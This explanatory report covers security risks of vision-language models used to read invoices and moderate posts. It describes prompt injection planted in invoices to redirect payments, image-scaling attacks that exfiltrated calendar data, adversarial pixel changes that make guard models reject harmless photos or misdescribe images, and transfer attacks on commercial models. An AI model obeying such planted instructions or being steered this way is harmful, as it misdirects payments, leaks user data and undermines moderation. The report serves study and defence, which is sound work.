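# Security risks of vision-language models in content moderation, fraud screening and document processing

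## How vision-language models read images and how their inputs can be manipulated

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Organisations use these models to review social media posts, read invoices and expense receipts, check identity documents and screen job applications. In most of these uses, the image comes from someone outside the team that runs the model, and that person may gain from a wrong answer. For example, a seller may want a banned advert to pass review, or an employee may want to be reimbursed for a meal that never took place. The system's security therefore depends partly on how the sender can alter the image, or the file that contains it, before the model processes it.

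Invoices are a convenient example because the process has few steps and the possible loss is clear. A supplier sends a bill, software reads it, and money leaves the customer's account.

### Why organisations use these models

For decades, companies either paid staff to type in invoices or used optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a picture of text into characters. OCR relied on a template that specified where each supplier printed the date and the total, so every new layout needed a new template. General-purpose language models handle unfamiliar layouts much better. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro three worked examples and tested it on synthetic Spanish electricity bills with a different design. About 95% of the values it extracted were correct. An earlier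 machine-learning method had reached 92% on designs from its training data but only 67% on a new one. The two tests used different unfamiliar designs, so the gap between 95% and 67% is only approximate.

Those models received text that a conversion tool had extracted from the PDF. Giving the model an image of the page often works even better. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (Berghaus, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on three public collections of invoices and receipts, once with page images and once with converted text. On scanned invoices, the best model got 92.71% of fields right from images, against 64.03% for the best result from text. On scanned receipts, the figures were 87.46% and 47.00%. Text sometimes worked better on clean, computer-made invoices, where the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, got 45.69% of fields right from images and 84.59% from text. On those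 invoices, the weakest field was the IBAN, the international bank account number that determines where the money goes, because models confused zeros with letters.

Page images are also a poor choice for some long files. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026) found that feeding a whole scanned PDF to the model gave the lowest accuracy in every combination tested, while a staged process that used OCR first reached up to 87.27%. So companies have good reasons both to adopt these models and to feed them documents in different ways.

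### From upload to payment

Suppose a cleaning firm emails its customer a one-page PDF invoice for €1,240, with a bank account number at the bottom.

The customer's software first converts the file into a format the model can process. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the company's service turns each page of a PDF into an image and supplies the page's extracted text alongside it. The service may then shrink the image, because larger images take more computation to process. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of a scanned A4 page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. The page exceeds the limit for the company's standard models, so the service reduces it to 924 by 1,307, which discards about a quarter of the pixels. Users can ask the service to reject oversized images instead of shrinking them, except for PDF pages, whose image size the service sets.

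Next, the vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers that the language part of the model can use. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual method. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and converts each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The encoder then adjusts each embedding using the others, so that it also carries information about the rest of the image.

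Vision-language models can compress images severely. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring ones to produce 256 embeddings. Each embedding covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, which on a full page of print would include parts of several lines.

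The language part then processes the image embeddings and the customer's instructions as one sequence. The instructions might be to return the invoice number, the total and the bank account in a fixed format. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this process in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL, where image patch embeddings enter the language model's context in the same way as word embeddings. The model generates its answer from this sequence piece by piece.

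Finally, other software acts on the model's answer. *Invoice Information Extraction* (Yashwant, Paikray and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual controls. The software can check that the net amount, tax and any rounding add up to the gross amount. It can also compare the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received, which accountants call three-way matching. If the checks pass and the model's stated confidence is high enough, the system approves the payment. Otherwise, it sends the invoice to a member of staff. Some organisations add a guard model, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe before another system uses them.

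### Three routes into the model

The cleaning firm's invoice can reach the model in three ways, and in each the model can receive something different from what a person sees on screen.

The text layer is the machine-readable text stored inside a file such as a PDF. Processing it takes little computation, but it may not match the visible page. It can contain words that readers wouldn't notice, and people have hidden text this way in real job applications and court filings. It can also omit text that is plainly visible. The tool that Gómez and Sánchez used to convert their electricity bills missed text in the margins, inside images and within graphics.

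OCR reads the visible page, so it ignores text that exists only in the file's hidden layer. But it makes mistakes and can lose the layout that shows which number belongs to which label.

Giving the model an image of the page instead of the text layer preserves the layout, but the image changes when software resizes it and the encoder compresses it. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed that an image can look harmless at full size and reveal written instructions once a service has shrunk it. Google's Vertex AI Studio continued to show users the large, harmless version. Trail of Bits advises companies to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and to show users the exact image that the model receives.

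The input format can affect a model's answer even without an attacker. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2026) compares how four commercial models answered the same questions about the same documents, using OCR text, page images or both. Images led to more correct answers than text on average, but on 19% to 25% of questions, only one of those two formats led to a correct answer. When the models had to process whole documents, images cost $2.78 per hundred questions and text cost $1.48. Answers from images also took nearly twice as long. A company that handles millions of pages may well choose text for its cost and speed alone.

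The form in which a model receives a document also affects how often it obeys commands hidden there. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, planted commands in documents that a model was supposed to use only as a source of facts. The commands asked it to add a marker to its answer or change the answer's format. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B carried them out 70.96% of the time when it received the original text, 41.80% with an OCR transcript of the page, and 1.11% with the page image. Page images are still not safe, because the same model obeyed 77.96% of the time from page images when the planted command told it to replace its answer with a fixed phrase.

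Customers do not always know whether a model receives their documents as text, images or both. OpenAI's *File inputs* states that the company's models receive both text and page images from a PDF, but only text from a Word file, not its embedded pictures. One way of using Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service gives the model only text unless the customer turns on citations. Anthropic says that in its Claude app, the model receives text and visual elements from PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text from longer ones. A company that tests its system on short PDFs may therefore learn little about how it handles long ones.

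### Altered pixels, written instructions and forged content

A dishonest sender has three broad ways to tamper with the cleaning firm's invoice.

One way to manipulate a model's input is an adversarial perturbation, a small, calculated change to an image's pixels that makes the model misread it. The attacker usually finds this change by following the model's internal calculations. The attack works because changes too slight for a person to notice can make the encoder produce quite different embeddings. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attacked two small document models, Pix2Struct and Donut, with images of real invoices. They spread the change thinly over the whole page or confined it to a patch that could pass for a stamp or logo, and they could make the models give answers of their choice. A change designed to spoil the answers to several known questions did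 not seem to spoil the answers to new ones. Pintore and colleagues call the results forged documents, although the words and figures that a person reads on them remain true.

Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means placing text in material that a model has to process so that the model obeys the text or is swayed by it. This is possible because the language part of the model receives its instructions and the document in a single sequence, and must rely on its training to distinguish which of the two has authority. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) reports that human testers put an instruction at the foot of an ordinary-looking invoice for a streaming service. For one combination of task and planted goal, the attack worked on all four models tested when the invoice arrived as text and on three of them when it arrived as an image. The researchers suggest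 that the invoice setting helped, because a further payment looks like a normal next step after a bill.

*AutoDojo* (2026) describes a similar case in which a user asks an AI assistant to pay a bill, but an attacker has planted text in the bill to redirect the money to their own account. A guard model called PIGuard removed the standard version of this text, leaving the assistant with no harmful instruction to follow. A related method, data injection, sways the model with hidden content that contains no instructions, such as a list of skills that a job applicant does not have.

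The remaining way to manipulate the input is to forge a document, so that its visible content is false, by editing a real one or generating the whole thing. A fraudster could copy the cleaning firm's invoice and put in a different bank account number. The model may read this invoice perfectly and still cause a wrong payment. Altered pixels and written instructions are attacks on the model that often wouldn't affect a careful employee who looked at the page, but a good forgery would deceive the employee as well. A better encoder does not solve the problem, because the forgery exploits the assumption that a document that looks right is right. Arithmetic checks do little either, because a forger can make the sums add up. The customer needs information from elsewhere, such as the purchase order or the bank details it already holds for the supplier.

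### Who can attack, what they damage and how researchers count

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target model's internal parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and, in some cases, see the results. Pintore and colleagues assumed that the attacker had white-box access and knew the question the customer's system would ask. They acknowledge that this may seem unrealistic and treat their results as an upper limit on what such an attack could do. Few fraudsters have the parameters of a commercial model, but they don't need any parameters to use written instructions or forgeries. They can also build an attack on one of the many capable models that are free to download, then use it against a model they cannot inspect, which is known as a transfer attack.

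Attacks also differ in what they damage:

- **Correctness**, which security specialists call integrity, suffers when the system gives a wrong answer, such as a false total or account number.
- **Availability** suffers when the system stops being useful. Pintore and colleagues call their version "Denial of Answer": the altered invoice makes the model answer wrongly whatever the correct answer was. A company that received many such files would have to go back to reading them by hand.
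- **Confidentiality** suffers when private information gets out. Trail of Bits used a shrunken image to make Google's Gemini command-line tool send a user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The tool's settings allowed it to take such actions without asking the user first.

A model that reads invoices and can only fill in a form poses little confidentiality risk, but the risk grows if it can also open other files or send messages.

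The most common measure in this research is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Each study defines success for itself, and the definition can change the reported rate considerably. In *VisInject* (2026), researchers altered the pixels of a scanned shipping bill to make a small model, DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, produce a phrase about a card number. The model never produced the phrase, but it described the bill as a payment receipt and invented fields for an account number and a bank. This would be a success if any damaged answer counted, but a failure if the exact phrase were required. The researchers put it in a middle category, which held only 17 of the 6,615 pairs of answers they examined.

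Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. In one test, Liu and colleagues counted a document as attacked if any one of several planted commands worked. With eight commands, the success rate for changing the format of Qwen's answer reached 100%, whether Qwen read page images or text. A low success rate for a single attempt is therefore little reassurance when an attacker can send invoices every week.

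Systems that screen for fraud or banned content need two further measures: false positives, which are harmless items the system wrongly flags, and false negatives, which are harmful or forged items it wrongly passes. Studies of data extraction use "false positive" differently. For Gómez and Sánchez, it includes a value the model supplied for a field missing from the invoice, an error Mistral-small made more often than Gemini. Yashwant and colleagues recommend that companies also track the false auto-approval rate, which covers invoices the system wrongly approved without human review.

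Because fraud is rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most of the invoices staff review are genuine. Suppose 20 of 10,000 invoices are forged, and a screening system flags 1% of the genuine ones and misses a quarter of the forgeries. Staff would receive about 115 flagged invoices, of which 15 were forged, and the company would pay the other five forgeries. A stricter setting might catch some of those five, but it would also delay payment to more honest suppliers.

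## Meta's move to AI review of posts and adverts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is handing much of its review of posts and adverts from people to large language models. Users put hundreds of billions of items on the two services in one quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Some of those users want to post things that the rules forbid, and they control every pixel of the images they send.

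### From announcement to rollout

For years Meta has used software to detect spam and abuse, and has paid firms such as Accenture to supply human reviewers. On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on those firms. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI*, which reprints Bloomberg's report, adds that the new tools use large language models. Meta wrote that it would deploy the systems once it had seen them consistently outperform its current methods, but Bloomberg quotes the company as if they already did.

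The change went faster than "a few years" suggested. In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the review requests that would otherwise have gone to people. According to the summary in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta planned to raise that share to about nine in ten for certain content types by the end of 2026.

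Other outlets disagreed about what the 90% measures. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* applies it to review employees. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies it to staff in the headline and to tasks in the text, and does not mention that it is limited to certain content types. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* gives it as a share of the workload for specific formats, as heise online does. The 90% is almost certainly a share of workload, because the figure of one half also counts requests rather than people. It does not measure job losses, which will follow, starting with contractors whose agreements Meta does not renew. It also does not cover posts that Meta's older software already handled without a person. Heise online does not name the content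 types, so it is unclear whether they include photographs and videos.

The Financial Times's sources said the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denies that cost is the motive and cites quality instead. Another argument for the change is that it would spare people harmful work. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT, reports that 140 former moderators at one consultancy were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder after work that exposed them to violence and abuse.

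According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), staff will still write the rules, train and evaluate the models, make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and inform law enforcement where the law requires it. Meta does not promise that staff will make the first decision to disable an account or decide whether to remove a single post.

### What Meta's results leave out

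Meta reported results from early tests in its March announcement. The new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. They also stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which any review team had caught. User reports about impersonators of the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%. In a broader test, another system, which can recognise fake shops, cut views of adverts containing scams and other serious violations by 7%.

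These figures are hard to interpret without the underlying error rates. A 60% fall in mistakes could mean a drop from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%, and Meta does not say whether it counts wrong removals, missed violations or both. It says it compares the models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, but it doesn't describe the posts in the tests or how it chose them. The later figures are much more modest. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, another summary of the Financial Times report, says that in tests since March the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. Heise online describes these as averages, so the March examples may have been Meta's best ones.

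Meta also does not say how the systems perform against people who are trying to deceive them. This is a serious gap, because the company wants to use AI where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as in scams and drug sales. The 5,000 scam attempts came from real criminals, but they had presumably designed them to get past the older defences. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked the company to publish the results of its red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, welcomed the possible gains, including fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

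Hutchinson reports that hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. The bot could act on accounts, which a moderation model may not be able to do, so the case is weak evidence of how often moderation would fail. But it shows that people will look for ways to deceive Meta's AI when they can gain from it.

The role of images is just as unclear. One system detected that a fake sporting goods shop used a genuine logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address, so it probably had some way to read images. Another identified a stolen account by a new location, a changed password and profile edits, which requires no image. Meta does not say what share of the reviewed posts contain images, or whether its models receive the image itself or a description from other software.

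Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, for moderation, according to the Financial Times. A test of one model is weak evidence about another, particularly about how well it resists deliberate deception, because two models can fail on different images. Employees told the newspaper that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that Meta had too few measures of their performance. Meta rejects the criticism.

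### The figures since the rollout

Meta has since published its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of the year, which puts the precision of removals at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines this as the estimated share of posts it acted against that had broken the rules, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. The share of removals that were wrong has therefore not risen noticeably, but the figures combine decisions by language models, older software and people.

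Precision doesn't measure how many harmful posts a system misses. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful posts, removes 500 of them, and wrongly removes 50 harmless ones. Its precision is about 91%, although half of the harmful posts are still online.

Meta's published measure of missed content is prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people view breaks a given rule. Prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both services, which Meta attributes to real-world events.

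Part of the reported fall in nudity may come from a change in how Meta measures it. In March, the company said that it had begun to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. When Meta changed how it trained its reviewers in late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and the company attributed the apparent increase to different labelling. Measuring prevalence with AI also creates a security problem, because if one model removes posts and a similar model estimates how many it missed, an image that evades both will not be counted.

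### Posters who try again

A person whose picture Meta removes can alter it and post it again. In most image classification, such as plant identification, the subject does not respond to the result.

Meta gives these posters useful feedback. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) explains that when Meta removes a post, it tells the user what kind of violation it found and points them to the rule. It may also give the account a strike, though some violations bring none. A first strike usually brings only a warning, and strikes expire after a year. The account in that case had more than 70,000 followers. Meta had restricted it ten times, including seven times for 30 days, but the restrictions only stopped it from broadcasting live. Its owner also had other accounts.

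Even a good model may let a banned picture through if someone tries enough altered versions. If it wrongly passes 5% of them and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 versions has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, because each removal helps the poster decide what to change, which could raise the chance of success. However, strikes might close the account before the twentieth attempt. Once a version gets through, other people can copy it.

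Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed over 344,000 adverts for apps that create fake nude images of people. The total does not show how many adverts came from the same advertisers or how many got through, but a reviewer handling that many will see many variations of the same kind of advert.

Meta could make repeated attempts to evade review harder by telling posters less, for instance by quietly showing a suspect post to fewer people instead of removing it. But this would also leave honest users with no explanation and nothing to appeal against. The Oversight Board wants Meta to give detailed reasons and fair appeals when it disables accounts, and the EU's Digital Services Act obliges platforms to explain their decisions. Meta therefore needs a system that works even when attackers know why their last attempt failed.

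### The cost of each kind of error

The Oversight Board's case shows the harm that a missed post can do. In the year before Meta disabled the account in 2025, its owner published two posts with a bullseye over a female journalist's face. One contained nothing else intelligible, so software that read only text would have found no threat in it. Meta did not review either post quickly and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. After the first complaint, it removed a different post, which contained a sexual insult. It found the threats after the second complaint and permanently disabled the account. The journalist told the Board that the harassment had forced her to take security measures that restricted her work and private life.

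The Board invited comments on the case and received more than 750 that met its terms. Most made the opposite complaint, that Meta had disabled their accounts for reasons they did not understand or thought were wrong. Many said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content. Others had lost business contacts, or believed that software had rejected their appeals without human review. People who feel wronged are more likely to write in, so the comments cannot show how common such errors are. The Board does not say that the new language models caused the errors.

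As with invoices, a stricter setting misses fewer harmful posts but removes more harmless ones, while a better model can reduce both errors. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* notes that a system that handles language and context poorly can remove both too much and too little. Attackers can exploit either error, since they can also alter a harmless image so that a model classifies it as unsafe.

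### Words that people see and models miss

*When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, December 2025) shows how badly models can read some harmful images. It introduces CamHarmTI, a benchmark of more than 4,500 posts that each combine a picture with a sentence. The sentence is harmless alone, but the picture contains a camouflaged word that changes the sentence's meaning. In one example, a pleasant family scene on a beach becomes an encouragement to suicide. The posts cover hate speech, violence, harassment, terrorism and self-harm.

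The researchers used three kinds of picture. In the first, the scene as a whole suggests the word. In the second, recognisable objects such as shells spell it out. In the third, it appears as faint differences in brightness. They tested 12 models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and several that anyone can download. As a control, they showed the models the same text in black on white, which ChatGPT-4o read correctly every time.

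The table shows the percentage of camouflaged words that people and two of the models recognised. The last column gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from Alibaba, after Li and colleagues trained it on examples from the benchmark.

| How the word appears | People told to look for it | ChatGPT-4o | Qwen before training | Qwen after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | 95.75 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 89.33 |
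| Objects | 97.00 | 90.6 | 70.44 | 97.75 |
| Brightness | 98.25 | 6.8 | 4.88 | 76.40 |

No model recognised more than 2.1% of the words in the whole-scene pictures. The paper's abstract gives this as ChatGPT-4o's score, but the detailed results list it under LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download.

The human scores also need to be treated with caution, because they come from only four people, who knew that the pictures contained hidden words. A separate group of 114 people, who did not know this, judged whether posts were harmful. They were right 64% to 89% of the time, depending on the kind of picture and whether they used a phone or a desktop computer. Their situation was closer to a moderator's, and their results suggest that human reviewers would miss a fair number of these posts too. The models still did much worse on the whole-scene pictures, where Gemini 2.5 Pro judged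 7.9% of posts harmful, compared with 64% to 71% for people.

Every post in the benchmark is harmful, so a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score for judging harm. LLaVA-1.5-13B labelled 38.9% of the whole-scene posts harmful but read the word in only 0.4% of them, so something other than the word must usually have triggered that label. The benchmark does not measure how many harmless holiday photographs such a model would remove.

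Li and colleagues trained only the vision encoders of Qwen and LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 500 examples of each kind of picture. Recognition rose by an average of 55.94 percentage points across the two models and three kinds of picture, and the models' performance on a general test hardly changed. Training just the early part of Qwen's encoder worked almost as well as training all of it. Giving models three worked examples made little difference, and models with a much larger language part were no better at recognising the words. The weakness therefore seems to lie mainly in how the encoder processes the picture.

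Shrinking the images also helped the models find the words. A moderation system could therefore check each picture at more than one size, although shrinking can also make hidden instructions readable to the model, as in the Trail of Bits attack.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to Meta. The 12 models did not include Muse Spark, newer models may read such pictures better, and Meta could train its own models on similar examples. But the researchers tested the improvement on the same three kinds of camouflage they had used in training, and a poster whose picture fails to get past review can try another kind.

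## Altered pixels that change what a model sees

People can read the camouflaged words that Li and colleagues tested, at least once they know to look for them. An adversarial perturbation is harder to spot because it adds nothing that a person would recognise. Attackers can use one to get a harmful picture past review or to get a harmless one rejected. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless photographs and got guard models to reject them in about four out of five attempts.

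### Harmless photographs that guard models reject

In this scenario, the person who uploads the picture is the victim. The attacker, perhaps a competitor of the service, puts altered pictures of landscapes, pets and everyday objects on social media or in free image libraries. Other people download them and use them in ordinary requests, such as asking an image editor to remove the background. The guard model labels these requests unsafe, and the service refuses them. If this happens often, users lose trust in the service, and some may turn off its safety checks where they can.

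The attacker cannot know what each user will ask, so the altered picture has to trigger a rejection whatever text comes with it. Shi and colleagues also assume white-box access to the guard model, which is realistic if a service uses an unmodified, freely available model such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision.

The altered picture must also look normal, or people would not share it. The researchers therefore let each colour value in the image change by at most a few per cent of the range from darkest to brightest. Within that limit, they looked for the change that would bring the picture's embedding closest to the embeddings of unsafe pictures. This can work because a photograph contains hundreds of thousands of colour values, and tiny changes to them can move the embedding a long way if they all push it in the same direction.

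In simplified form, the attacker's goal is:

maximise (1/N) Σⱼ sim( f(x + δ), zⱼ ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the harmless picture, δ is the change to it, and f is the vision encoder that turns the result into an embedding. The embeddings of N unsafe pictures are z₁ to z_N, and "sim" measures how similar two embeddings are. The condition on the right prevents any single colour value from changing by more than ε. The full method gives more weight to the unsafe pictures that are easiest to approach and also takes account of the guard model's answers to some sample requests.

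Earlier attacks altered a photograph so that its embedding moved closer to that of a single unsafe picture. If that picture shows a fight on a dark street, its embedding reflects the darkness, the street and the clothes as well as the violence, and the altered photograph can move closer to it by picking up any of these. The guard model may then reject the photograph with one request and accept it with another. Using many unsafe pictures as targets favours what makes them unsafe, such as violence, over incidental details that vary from picture to picture. Shi and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 38% with one unsafe picture to 82% with 50 and 85% with 100.

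### Results on four guard models

The researchers tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM on 100 photographs from each of two public collections. They paired each photograph with ten requests that a language model had written for it, such as a question about the colour of a van. They had not used any of these requests to design the attack.

The paper reports a success rate of 78% to 84%, but its detailed results vary a little more. Under the looser of two limits on pixel changes, success rates range from 75.6% for ShieldVLM to 85.9% for Qwen-Guard. With the limit halved, they still range from 70.4% to 80.6%.

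Older methods did worse. On Llama Guard, with one of the collections and the looser limit, the new method succeeded 82.8% of the time, compared with 59.2% for matching a single unsafe picture and 62.2% for a more elaborate matching method. Another method ignored embeddings and trained the picture to produce the answer "unsafe". It succeeded on 96.5% of the requests used in training, but only 68.7% of new ones.

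An attacker can also choose which violation the model reports. By using only unsafe pictures of one type, Shi and colleagues made Llama Guard label harmless photographs as violent crime in 80.6% of attempts and as sex-related crime in 79.8%. On a platform that gives users strikes or closes their accounts, such a false label could do more harm than a refused request.

The attack is better suited to harming particular people than to disrupting a whole service. If one upload in 10,000 contained an altered picture and the attack worked 80% of the time, the guard model would wrongly reject only eight more uploads in every 100,000. But an attacker could cause one seller or journalist a lot of trouble by sending them just a few altered pictures.

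It is also uncertain whether people would notice the changes. Shi and colleagues claim the changes are imperceptible, citing sample pictures and an automatic measure of visual difference, which was about 50% higher under the looser limit. They did not report a test with human viewers.

### Reaching models whose parameters are secret

Attackers who cannot inspect a model can still try a transfer attack, which uses pictures built on a different model. Shi and colleagues built each of their pictures on a single guard model, and the pictures fooled the other three in only 0.7% to 3.7% of attempts. They attribute the low rates to differences between the vision encoders, and present them as an advantage for a competitor, whose own guard model would be unaffected. But attackers who want their pictures to transfer usually build them on several public encoders at once, which favours changes that affect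 features the encoders share.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, used eight public encoders in this way to attack GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took 100 pairs of unrelated pictures and altered the first picture in each pair so that a model would describe the second. They chose where to concentrate the changes by covering parts of each picture and observing how a model's description changed. In their examples, all three models described a panda as a dog and a pizza as elephants.

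One version of the attack used a free model for this step and did not contact the commercial models until the final test. It succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini and 64% on Claude. The other version sent the target model 121 queries per picture, at a cost of 15 to 21 US cents, and succeeded 97%, 85% and 70% of the time. Two older methods already worked more than 80% of the time on GPT-5 and Gemini, so the new method was clearly better only on Claude, where the older ones had reached 9% and 20%.

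These high rates depend on a lenient definition of success and on fairly large changes to the pixels. An automatic judge scored how similar the model's description was to a description of the target picture, from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.3 counted as success. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded under stricter conditions, for the version that queried the target model.

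| Condition | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test (score of at least 0.3) | 97 | 85 | 70 |
| Score of at least 0.5 | 69 | 59 | 31 |
| Score of at least 0.8 | 28 | 29 | 7 |
| Description includes all three target keywords | 22 | 17 | 13 |
| Half the permitted pixel change | 82 | 46 | 5 |
| A quarter of the permitted pixel change | 26 | 11 | 1 |

The lenient score seems reasonable. Three people judged 300 of the descriptions without knowing the automatic result and found that 77.7% matched the target picture, compared with 79.3% for the automatic judge. The attack can therefore usually make a model describe roughly the target scene, but it gets the details right much less often. The drop in success with smaller pixel changes is more encouraging for defenders, especially on Claude, where the attack almost stopped working.

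Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 altered pictures by hand to the ordinary web versions of the three models and report a success rate of 92%. That is higher than the average in their main test, and they don't explain how they chose the pictures, so it is weak evidence of how often the attack works. It does show that any processing the companies apply to uploads doesn't reliably remove the changes. Extra reasoning didn't help much either, since the attack that avoided contact with the target still worked 60% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in extended thinking mode.

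### Whether newer models resist better

There is some evidence that newer models are harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether pictures matched their captions. Its attack succeeded 73% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and 72% on GPT-4.1 Mini, but only 35% on GPT-5 Nano and 50% on GPT-5 Mini. Among larger models, it succeeded 56% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 45% on GPT-5.5.

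However, this attack changes a word in the caption as well as the pixels, and the word change seems to account for much of its success. In one of the researchers' tests on an older model, a basic pixel attack succeeded 8% of the time, while a basic change of one word succeeded 29% of the time. The new word also doesn't have to preserve the caption's meaning, so if the caption of a dog picture now mentions a cat, a model that answers "no match" is right. The improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may therefore have little to do with how well the models handle altered pixels, especially since Ren and colleagues allowed only an eighth of the pixel change that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used in their standard test.

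Other results show no steady improvement in newer models' resistance. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), the same attack succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports October tests on GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The strongest earlier attack steered these models towards a chosen picture about 45% of the time on average, while the new attack did so 66.7% of the time. On one GPT-5.6 model, success rose from 25.0% to 55.7%. A model that resists the attacks available at its release may be much easier to fool with attacks developed a few months later.

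Models also differ widely when the attacker does have inside access. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four small open models using only their vision encoders, which contain 1.6% to 18% of the models' parameters. Many models share a public encoder, so an attacker who recognises the encoder does not need the rest of the system.

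As in the October transfer study, the researchers altered one picture so that the model would describe a different one. In one example, a model described a military tank as an ambulance. Across 1,000 random pairs of pictures, the attack succeeded about 2% of the time on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision, 9% to 25% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 26% to 30% on FastVLM and 41% to 47% on IBM's Granite Vision. The ranges reflect different limits on how much the picture could be changed. The largest permitted change was about three times the looser limit in the guard model study, and people might well notice changes of that size.

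Phi is still vulnerable. When Zini and colleagues tried to spoil the description without steering it towards specific content, they succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model, including Phi. The 2% success rate shows only that this method could not control what Phi described. Another method might, since attacks on GPT-5 have had far more success even though its parameters are secret.

### From a wrong description to a wrong decision

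Most of these experiments measured how a model described an image, such as whether it described a pizza as elephants. A company that uses the model cares about the decision that follows. Descriptions and decisions are related, but one can change without the other.

To get a banned picture past moderation, an attacker may need only a description that omits the banned content, whatever else it says. The 93% in Zini and colleagues' second test is therefore more relevant to this attacker than the 2% to 47% in their first. But it does not measure how often banned pictures would evade moderation. The researchers used ordinary ImageNet photographs, and a model could misdescribe a violent picture in many ways that would still lead a moderator to remove it.

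Fraud requires more precise control over what the model reads. A dishonest employee gains nothing if a model describes a restaurant receipt as a picture of elephants, because the software would find no total or date and send the receipt to a member of staff. The employee needs the model to misread one number and read everything else correctly, and the descriptions by GPT-5, Gemini and Claude rarely matched the attackers' targets in such detail. Pintore and colleagues did change specific answers about invoices, but they had white-box access to two small document models. None of this section's experiments on commercial models measured decisions about receipts, invoices or identity documents.

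Shi and colleagues did measure a moderation decision, because a guard model's output is the label "safe" or "unsafe". They did not test a complete service, which might combine that label with the user's history or send the case to a person.

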